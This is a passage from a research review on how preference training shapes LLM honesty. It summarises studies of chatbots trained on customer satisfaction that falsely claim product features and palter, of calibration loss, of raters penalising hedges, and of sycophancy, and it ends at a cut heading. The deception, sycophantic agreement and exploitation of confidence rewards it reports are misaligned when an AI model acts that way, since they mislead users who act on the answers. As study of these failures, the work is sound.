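The last chatbot lies every time but gets the same index as the honest one, so Liang and colleagues also check the sign of r. The second chatbot still ranks the products correctly and has only lowered its threshold for saying yes, but its index rises too. A higher index can therefore indicate overselling as well as indifference. The formula also has no value for "the specification doesn't say", which is the honest answer when the information is missing.

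### What training on satisfaction did

These are the results for Llama-3-8B, before and after training:

| Specification of the cheapest product | Chatbot claimed it had the feature | Chatbot was non-committal | Chatbot claimed it lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Doesn't say | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

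After training, the chatbot claimed in most cases that the feature was present, regardless of what the specification showed. Llama-2-7B changed similarly, with false claims about missing features rising from 18.8% to 70.9%.

The model's internal estimates changed much less than its claims, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. If so, training for approval damaged honesty in particular, and a test that only counted false statements would not have distinguished this from confusion.

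They also report that deception grew more when the specification didn't mention a feature than when it showed the feature to be missing. This is true in percentage points, with a rise of 64 in the first case and 56 in the second. But the relative increase was larger for missing features, about which false claims increased almost sixfold, compared with fourfold for unsupported claims about unmentioned features.

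Some of the damage came from paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Paltering passes a narrow test of truthfulness that checks only for false statements, but fails a broader one that also checks whether an answer misleads. For example, one customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the chatbot named the two models that had one and picked the cheaper. After training, it recommended a third model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised its price and bagless design, without mentioning that the specification didn't give that model's filter type.

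Paltering also became more harmful to customers. On a scale where a bad purchase scores −1 and the best purchase scores 1, paltering was associated with a benefit 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards, with other misleading tactics held constant. An AI judge labelled the answers. Human annotators doing the same task agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, but the AI judge matched them wherever at least 80% of them agreed.

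This was an extreme form of preference training. The chatbots, taken from the earlier shop study, were small models without factuality training, and an AI judge had rewarded them for satisfaction at the end of the chat. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, the four misleading tactics that Liang and colleagues tracked rose by about 8 to 10 points each, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shop study. The shop figures therefore don't reliably predict the size of the effect elsewhere.

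The evidence about what the chatbot believes is weaker than the evidence about what it claims. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of one token may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The forced choice between yes and no is also a problem when the specification doesn't cover the question, because a chatbot that doesn't know the answer still has to split its probability between the two.

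### Whether a model has beliefs to report

Calling the chatbot dishonest assumes that it has something like a belief, and philosophers disagree about whether language models do. The simplest argument that they do is that people naturally say a model knows that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out this argument and raises the difficulty that a model could represent something internally without believing it. A belief is defective if it is false, but many other representations are not. For example, a model may represent the plot of a novel, and that representation isn't defective just because the plot is invented.

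*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that an internal state must meet to count as a belief. It allows that language models may have no such state, in which case talk of their beliefs would be much less useful.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think that researchers who attribute degrees of confidence to models mean it literally, and that models may well have them, though the evidence is inconclusive. But even if models have degrees of confidence, the methods for measuring them may not track them, in which case most of the published attributions would be false. This doubt applies directly to the index.

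*The MASK Benchmark* uses consistency checks to help establish what a model believes, and larger models pass them more often. A stable answer across related questions is better evidence of a belief than a single multiple-choice probability, but it isn't conclusive, since a model could learn to repeat a stock answer.

Another response is to set aside the question of belief. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) judges an assertion by whether the system had grounds for it, regardless of the system's internal state. If a chatbot gives a delivery date without access to any tracking data, its assertion is unjustified whether or not it believed the date.

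The main shop result does not depend on reading the chatbot's beliefs. The specification in the prompt showed that the product lacked the feature, yet the trained chatbot said the product had it 67.9% of the time. Only the explanation that the chatbot internally kept track of the truth depends on reading its beliefs.

When a model answers from memory, as factuality-trained models usually do, it is harder to judge its honesty without asking what it has stored. If a model claims that Mary I fought a battle outside London in 1553, a researcher can show that the claim is false by checking a history book. To call the model dishonest, the researcher also needs evidence of what it had stored about 1553, and the doubts about measurement apply fully to that evidence.

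### Making a false promise cost something

Ratings given after the outcome remove much of the reward for overselling. This holds even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong, because the chatbot's promises can't change them. In one scenario from the earlier shop study by Liang and colleagues, no product had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on outcomes told the customer so, while the one trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. In the human trial, people's first impressions correlated with how much they benefited only for the chatbot trained on outcomes.

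However, rewarding good outcomes is not quite the same as rewarding honesty. Suppose a chatbot internally estimates a 60% chance that the cheapest product on offer has the required feature. By the study's measure, buying it scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 on average, which is better than buying nothing. The chatbot gets the same average score whether it says the product has the feature or honestly says it "probably" does, as long as the customer buys it. Outcome feedback therefore penalises claims that lead people to bad decisions, but neither rewards nor penalises overstated confidence that leads to good ones.

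### When a false statement would help

People often accept small falsehoods that serve the listener, such as rounding the time to the nearest five minutes. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) tested how language models handle this conflict by making them tour guides in a forest of edible mushrooms. The guide knows how much each colour and pattern adds to the taste. Tourists don't know this, and each picks one mushroom from a patch of three.

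In one version, red adds 2 points, green 0 and blue −2, while stripes add 1, spots 0 and solid colouring −1. A patch contains a blue striped mushroom (−1), a red solid one (+1) and a red spotted one (+2). The false message "Spotted is worth +1" leads the tourist to the best mushroom, while the true message "Striped is worth +1" leads to the worst. The prompt gives the guide all the values, so a false message contradicts information the model has, much as in the shop.

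Liu and colleagues fitted each model's choices to a weighted sum,

$$U = \lambda\,U_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{honest}},$$

where U_honest is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one, and U_helpful is the average taste of the mushroom that a tourist picks after hearing the message. A λ of 0 means that only truth counts, and a λ of 1 means that only the tourist's benefit does. A second fitted parameter measures how consistently the model follows this formula instead of choosing at random.

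In the first experiment, models could choose any of 30 messages. In the second, they had to say a given message or stay silent, and the messages put honesty and helpfulness in conflict. The results below compare two pretrained models with their chat versions. Liu and colleagues treat these as the models before and after RLHF. "With reasoning" means the prompt asked the model to explain its choice before answering.

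| Pretrained model → chat version | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice: true messages | 41% → 59% | 63% → 91% |
| Free choice: helpful messages | 51% → 74% | 61% → 72% |
| Free choice: λ | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.55 → 0.50 |
| Forced conflict: λ | No usable estimate | 1.00 → 0.08 |
| Forced conflict with reasoning: λ | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.05 |

When they could choose freely, both chat versions were more truthful and more helpful than the pretrained models. Many patches have a message that is both true and useful, and the chat versions chose it more often. Llama's weighting shifted towards helpfulness relative to truthfulness, but its chat version was still truthful more often because its choices also became less random.

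In the forced conflict, Mixtral's choices shifted from favouring only the tourist's benefit to favouring truth almost exclusively. The share of its statements that were true rose from 30% to 76%. When Llama reasoned first, its λ also moved towards honesty, but its share of true statements hardly changed (30% and 31%). Without reasoning, the chat version of Llama stayed silent every time, so λ could not be fitted.

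When the chat version of Mixtral had a free choice, reasoning before answering reduced its share of true messages from 91% to 57% and raised its share of helpful ones from 72% to 83%. In one case it reasoned correctly that the green spotted mushroom was the best, then told the tourist that green was worth +1 when it was worth −1. GPT-4 told the truth in practically every trial, with or without reasoning, and was helpful about 90% of the time.

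The comparison between pretrained and chat models doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the chat models also had supervised fine-tuning. Pretrained models also follow instructions poorly. Only 43% of pretrained Mixtral's responses in the forced conflict were usable, and its λ of 1.00 may partly reflect a failure to understand the task.

Still, these results conflict with the shop results, probably because the models were trained differently. The shop chatbots learned only from the satisfaction of customers who couldn't see the specifications. General chat models learn from judgements on a wide range of requests, and some judges are told to consider honesty too, as in the study by Bai and colleagues. Preference training has no fixed effect on honesty, and it can make a model stricter about the truth than people are. Human guides in the original mushroom experiment became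 more willing to say something false as it became more useful, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly refused unless the prompt allowed it to lie.

### How calibration deteriorates

Honesty, broadly defined, includes conveying how sure the model is. Researchers usually measure calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy, with expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in each of 60 answers and gets 45 right (75%), and is 60% confident in each of 40 answers and gets 24 right (60%), the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

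Pretrained models generally do well on this measure, because predicting text rewards accurate probabilities. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models become poorly calibrated after RLHF or DPO, a pattern OpenAI first described in GPT-4. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern in newer models when it tested pretrained models from five families and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The pretrained models made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors each, and post-training multiplied these by 10 to 35. Calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B. These comparisons again cover all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of the preference stage.

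The RLHF objective alone can produce this effect. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer to a certain kind of question 70% of the time and one alternative 30% of the time, and the favoured answer is right for 70% of the questions. The model is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that the reward model scores the favoured answer one point higher. At an optimisation strength of η = 3, the ideal trained model gives the favoured answer with probability

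$$\frac{0.7\,e^{3}}{0.7\,e^{3} + 0.3} \approx 0.98.$$

The favoured answer is still right for only 70% of the questions, so the model is now badly overconfident, even though its accuracy has improved. If the alternative is right whenever the favoured answer is wrong, a sampled answer was correct 58% of the time before training (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and is correct 69% of the time afterwards. This fits the observation in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that RLHF can hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

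Preference training complicates the use of a language model's probabilities as a measure of belief. Before this training, the probabilities estimate which text is likely to come next, but afterwards they also reflect which text earns reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a related finding that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's.

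Users rarely see the probabilities, only the wording and sometimes a stated number. DeVilling describes a model that reports 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", readers will take the 15 wrong answers to be as certain as the others.

### Raters mark down hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked three related GPT-3 models to indicate how sure they were, then counted expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". The pretrained and supervised models both used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF model did the reverse. Because the supervised model was tested separately, this comparison points to preference training as the cause more clearly than most do.

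An obvious explanation would be that raters like emphatic answers, but the preference data don't support it. Zhou and colleagues searched four public datasets, including WebGPT's comparisons and the data of Bai and colleagues:

| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| With an expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| With a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Both kinds of wording were slightly more common in rejected answers. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain answers somewhat more often than emphatic ones. Raters were biased against uncertainty and had no particular liking for emphasis. (One of the four datasets is synthetic, so not every choice came from a person.)

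The bias against hedged answers may be partly reasonable. Models in the same study were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% of the time when they hedged. If hedged answers in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters who could recognise errors would have rejected more of them regardless of wording. Zhou and colleagues did not control for accuracy.

A reward model can turn a small bias into a large one. Zhou and colleagues tested one trained on these datasets, and it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged answers implies that a judge would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. The test used short replies about capital cities, which are unlike most of the training data. The exact scores may therefore mean little, but policy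 optimisation would act on scores like these.

Dropping hedges matters because people take a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia game about little-known capitals, participants relied on an AI's plain answers about 90% of the time, nearly as often as on emphatic ones, and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident errors in the first 20 questions and later chose correctly only 86% of the time, even though the AI's wording was reliable by then. A group that saw five needlessly hedged correct answers recovered fully, to 98%.

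Well-placed hedges make an answer more helpful to people who will act on it. Training a model on preference data that penalizes these hedges makes it less honest and less useful, even if its win rate goes up.

### Correcting the reward for stated confidence

Reward models have a related bias toward answers with high numerical confidence scores. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made two copies of each answer and gave one a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other a random score from 7 to 10. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when judges had rejected the answer.

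They tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on such copies so that it prefers high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. (PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that RLHF usually uses.) The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Here r̂ is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. If the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 receives a reward of 3.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 2.2 when it states 10%. An answer that scores 1 receives 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%. High confidence now increases the reward only for answers that the reward model scores above average.

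The results for Llama 3 8B when it answers directly show the effect of the corrections. The second number in each cell measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Calibration error / separation | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.208 / 0.589 | 0.093 / 0.607 | 0.461 / 0.551 |
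| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 / 0.582 | 0.068 / 0.651 | 0.425 / 0.544 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 / 0.557 | 0.027 / 0.612 | 0.399 / 0.581 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 / 0.584 | 0.032 / 0.589 | 0.349 / 0.486 |

Both corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, lowered calibration error and kept accuracy close to that of ordinary PPO. They also kept most of ordinary PPO's gain in conversational quality over the supervised model. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the supervised model scored 7.34, ordinary PPO 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87.

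Separation barely improved, though, and sometimes fell. A model that is right 77% of the time and always states 77% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Much of the calibration gain seems to come from lowering confidence overall.

In the same table, RLHF with ordinary PPO lowered Llama 3's calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons, although Leng and colleagues describe this training as degrading calibration. Mistral-7B's calibration error rose in some comparisons and fell in others, mostly by small amounts.

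In their tests on grade-school maths problems, PPO raised Llama 3's accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and lowered its calibration error from 0.437 to 0.257 when the model reasoned before answering. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which is about 98% before PPO and over 99% after it. On that assumption, the calibration error fell because the model became more accurate, while its confidence stayed close to 100%. A fall in calibration error therefore doesn't show that a model expresses more uncertainty.

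PPO-C also has a design flaw. The stated confidence s enters the formula linearly, so the highest expected reward always comes from stating either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model expects an above-average score. A model that is 60% sure gains nothing by saying 60%. PPO-C still relies on the reward model to judge quality, so if the reward model scores the story of Mary's battle highly, PPO-C rewards telling it with complete confidence.

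### Rewards that make honest confidence pay

A proper scoring rule is a score that is best, on average, when the stated probability equals the true one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses such rules to train models that reason before answering. The standard reward for these models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so stated confidence has no effect on it. Its method, RLCR, subtracts the Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence q and the result a (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong):

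$$R = a - (q - a)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. If the model is 60% likely to be right, it scores 0.36 on average by stating 60%, 0.27 by stating 90% and 0.20 by stating 100%. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

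The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, but adding it to a correctness reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a model states confidence q and receives 1 + ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that is honestly 50% sure then gets 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, but it could get 0 by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. This strategy beats any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score avoids the problem because it is bounded. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates models exploiting confidence rewards on practical datasets.

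*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the Brier reward from another direction, by averaging over people with different tolerance for error. Imagine that each person has a threshold t and uses an answer only if the stated confidence exceeds it. Using a correct answer gains the person 2(1 − t), and using a wrong one loses 2t, so cautious people lose more from errors. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average benefit is

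$$\int_0^q 2(a - t)\,dt = 2qa - q^2 = a - (q-a)^2.$$

This is the reward described above. It links honest confidence directly to helpfulness, because at the same stated confidence, a casual reader can use an answer that a journalist would check first.

*ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes the model with a loss based on the Brier score and proves that this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence level closest to its true accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's reward and also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

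These rewards depend on judging whether each answer is correct, which is easy for a maths problem but hard for a biography with 40 claims. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes one way to extend them to longer text: the model gives a confidence score for every sentence, and a judge of factual accuracy determines the reward. As in any factuality training, the judge's errors affect what the model learns.

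The order of training also matters. If developers teach a model to state its confidence honestly and then apply preference training, a reward model like those that Leng and colleagues tested would reward it for raising its stated confidence again. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* fine-tunes models after RLHF or DPO and reports much better calibration with no loss of language ability or knowledge. For a factuality-trained model, this would mean adding a third stage after preference training, with a check that the model still gives the answers people preferred.

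## Sycophancy: agreeing with users who are wrong

Suppose a user writes, "I think Mary I won a battle outside London in 1553, but I'm not sure," and the model wrongly agrees. The error is sycophancy if the model gives the correct history when asked neutrally, but ignorance if it describes the battle then too. Researchers therefore usually test for sycophancy by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken belief attached.

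A model can be polite without being sycophantic. It can thank the user, remark that the mistake is an easy one to make, and still say that there was no battle. Agreement is also often right, since the user may have the facts straight or may be stating a personal preference, such as finding the Tudors dull. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where a model validates something that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Their AI grader labels the user's claim (valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and so on), places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags replies that fail to challenge a claim needing correction. A reply that never says "you're right" can still count as sycophantic if it fails to mention a problem.

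### Four tests from 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants of the time: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. All five had learned from human feedback. The four tests were:

- Biased feedback. The assistant commented on a maths solution, an argument or a poem. Its comments became more positive if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative if the user disliked it.
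- Caving in. After the assistant answered a question, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even when they had separately stated high confidence in the correct one.
- Suggested answers. The user added a wrong guess and said they were "really not sure" about it. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the least.
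- Repeated mistakes. The user asked for an analysis of a famous poem and named the wrong poet. The assistants often discussed the poem under the wrong name.

The poem test gives the strongest evidence about honesty, because Sharma and colleagues used 15 poems that every assistant could attribute correctly when asked. The assistants still accepted the wrong poet when a user named one. All five would have scored full marks on a factuality test that asked who wrote each poem.

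These tests don't show that human feedback caused the sycophancy, because they didn't include versions of the assistants from before preference training. To look for the cause, Sharma and colleagues analyzed the helpfulness comparisons from Bai and colleagues. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a logistic regression to predict the human choice from those features. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

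Optimising against the reward model used for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Sharma and colleagues also tested a version of the reward model whose input began with a short dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. When picking the best of several answers, this prompted version selected more truthful ones than the ordinary version did. So the reward model could already identify more truthful answers, but its ordinary scores didn't rank them higher reliably enough.

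### How much raters favour agreement

Three years later, Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the same question in three preference datasets: comparisons from Bai and colleagues, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries chose among four answers. They kept the conversations in which the user made a claim and graded how agreeable each answer was.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
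|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Some of this preference is reasonable, since raters were right to want valid claims affirmed. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was 14 to 15 points in the first two datasets and 4 in Community Alignment. When users were wrong, the results differed across datasets. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in the data of Bai and colleagues, and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

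Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally like it. They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favor agreement.

They did not train any models on this data. A weak preference in the data does not guarantee a weak effect on the model, because how much the preference grows depends on the optimisation.

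### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out the condition under which preference training makes a model more sycophantic. Take one prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Let p be the probability that the starting model agrees. Since ideal RLHF reweights each answer by e^{ηr}, write the average weight for each group as

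$$m_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\eta r} \mid \text{agrees}\big], \qquad m_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\eta r} \mid \text{corrects}\big].$$

The trained model then agrees with probability

$$p_\eta = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

and subtracting p gives the change:

$$p_\eta - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Only m₁ − m₀ can be zero or negative on the right-hand side, so preference training raises sycophancy on this prompt exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exponentiated reward than other answers under the starting model. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), which is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost never agrees.

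The same result is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{p_\eta}{1-p_\eta} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1 and every correction has a reward of 0. Then m₁/m₀ is e^η, and training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.7 at η = 1 and by 7.4 at η = 2. The table shows two models, one that agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before training and one that agrees 1% of the time.

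| Optimisation strength | Starts at 20% | Starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 40% | 2.7% |
| η = 2 | 65% | 6.9% |
| η = 5 | 97% | 60% |
| η = 10 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

When optimisation is weak, e^{ηr} is close to 1 + ηr, so comparing the two groups' average rewards is enough. Under stronger optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose agreeing answers still score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are so well put that they score 3. Agreement has the higher average, and a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time rises to 26% at η = 1. At η = 2 it falls to 8%, because the corrections that score 3 now dominate. The reverse can also happen, if a few flattering answers score far above everything else.

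#### From raters to rewards

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices and there is enough data, the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer the agreeing one. This average can favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten match-ups, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is absurd. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, which slightly favours correction.

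A rough calculation suggests that optimisation could turn the weak preference for agreement in the data of Bai and colleagues into a large increase in agreement. Where the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35. At η = 10, this gap multiplies the odds of agreement by about 35, taking a model from 1% to 26%, or from 20% to 90%. The real effect on false beliefs should be smaller, because many of the users in these comparisons were right and real training stops short of the ideal solution.

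Raters may prefer sycophantic answers because they find agreement kinder to the user, or because they share the user's misconception and think the answer is true. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent raters do. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, and the large gap for invalid moral claims in that dataset is consistent with the conjecture. However, the datasets differ in so many other ways that this is only weak evidence.

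### How far factuality training protects a model

If factuality training makes a model more confident about the facts, it can lower p, the chance that the model agrees with a false belief before preference training begins. In the worked example, a model that starts at 1% is much less likely to agree after light optimisation than one that starts at 20%.

Factuality training only delays sycophancy when the reward favours agreement. Lowering the rate of agreement from 20% to 1% divides the odds of agreement by about 25. With a reward gap of 1, preference training has reversed this by η = 3.2, where the factuality-trained model agrees 20% of the time. It reaches 50% at η = 4.6, compared with η = 1.4 for the model without factuality training. A smaller reward gap lengthens the delay in inverse proportion. If the reward favours correction, preference training does not reverse the reduction in agreement.

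A bigger doubt is whether factuality training lowers the right probability, since p in the formula is the chance of agreeing after the user has stated the false belief. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly vanishes for a model that stays confident whatever the user says. But the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested could identify who wrote the poems and still deferred to users who got it wrong. The biography prompts used by Tian, Lin and their colleagues ask for information without asserting anything false. A model trained on them might never mention the battle outside London unprompted but still agree with a user who brings it up.

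Factuality training also does little for subjects the model knows poorly. On these subjects, the starting model may be close to undecided, so p(1 − p) is near its maximum and even a small reward gap changes the answer substantially. Factuality training has no direct effect on questions without a checkable answer, such as whether the user was right to shout at a flatmate.

An experiment could measure how often an ordinary model and a factuality-trained one agree with users' false beliefs, before and after both receive the same human preference training. The formula predicts that the factuality-trained model would end up less sycophantic if it started that way and the reward gaps were the same for both models. It doesn't predict the size of the difference, which depends on the rewards.

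### How often the reward favours agreement

To measure how often reward models favor agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues took Sharma and colleagues' prompts and generated 128 answers to each, half under instructions to support the user's stance and half under instructions to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

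So on the other 60–70% of prompts, the average score favoured correction, and light preference training should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts. But it still pushes the model towards flattery on a large minority of prompts.

The 30–40% figure is uncertain. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to support the user may also have produced a warmer, less hedged style, which reward models could favour for its own sake. Their list of prompts includes 1,817 in which the user suggests the correct answer, and if the figure counts these, it overstates the problem. At least one prompt asks for the model's favourite colour. Commercial developers also use much larger reward models, although the share was similar across the three sizes tested.

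Shapira and colleagues sampled several answers from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest. They also compared a public model trained with PPO to the supervised model it came from, and found the PPO model more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts. This comparison is the closest these results come to a before-and-after test of preference training, but neither model is known to have had a factuality training stage.

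#### When an AI judge writes the preferences

AI judges can introduce the same bias through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics still rewarded it, including one for social harmony that favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

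They trained Llama 3.2 3B on each of 20 such rubrics and, for comparison, on 20 that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts and the second on 36.9%. The gap was small but grew steadily, as the theory predicts, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to cause trouble. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

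### A penalty for agreement

If the trouble is that m₁ exceeds m₀, a developer can subtract just enough reward from agreeing answers to make them equal. Suppose the penalty is λ for every answer that endorses a false belief. This multiplies m₁ by e^{−ηλ}. Setting the result equal to m₀ and solving for λ gives

$$e^{-\eta\lambda}\,m_1 = m_0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

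The formula takes the maximum with zero because no penalty is needed when the reward already favours correction. In the first worked example, λ is 1 at every strength, which cancels the whole advantage of agreeing. In the example with a few excellent corrections, λ is 0.33 at η = 1 and zero at η = 2.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one produced with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result. The penalty shifts probability between agreeing answers and corrections but leaves the proportions within each group as RLHF set them. So if preference training has taught the model to write clearer corrections, the model keeps that improvement.

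The penalty keeps sycophancy at its existing level. A factuality-trained model that agrees with a false belief 1% of the time stays at 1%, and one that agrees 20% of the time stays at 20%. The penalty is therefore well suited to use with factuality training, which would have to lower that rate beforehand.

In practice, the developer must know which prompts contain a false belief and have a detector that recognises agreement, and both are hard to get. Penalising agreement on every prompt would punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. The detector must also catch implicit agreement, because a model could avoid the penalty by no longer saying "yes, she won the battle" and instead answering questions about the aftermath as though she had won. Calculating λ separately for each prompt also takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all false-belief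 prompts, which prevents an increase in sycophancy only on average.

They did not test the penalty in training. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy when choosing the best of several answers. It is not yet known whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

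### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

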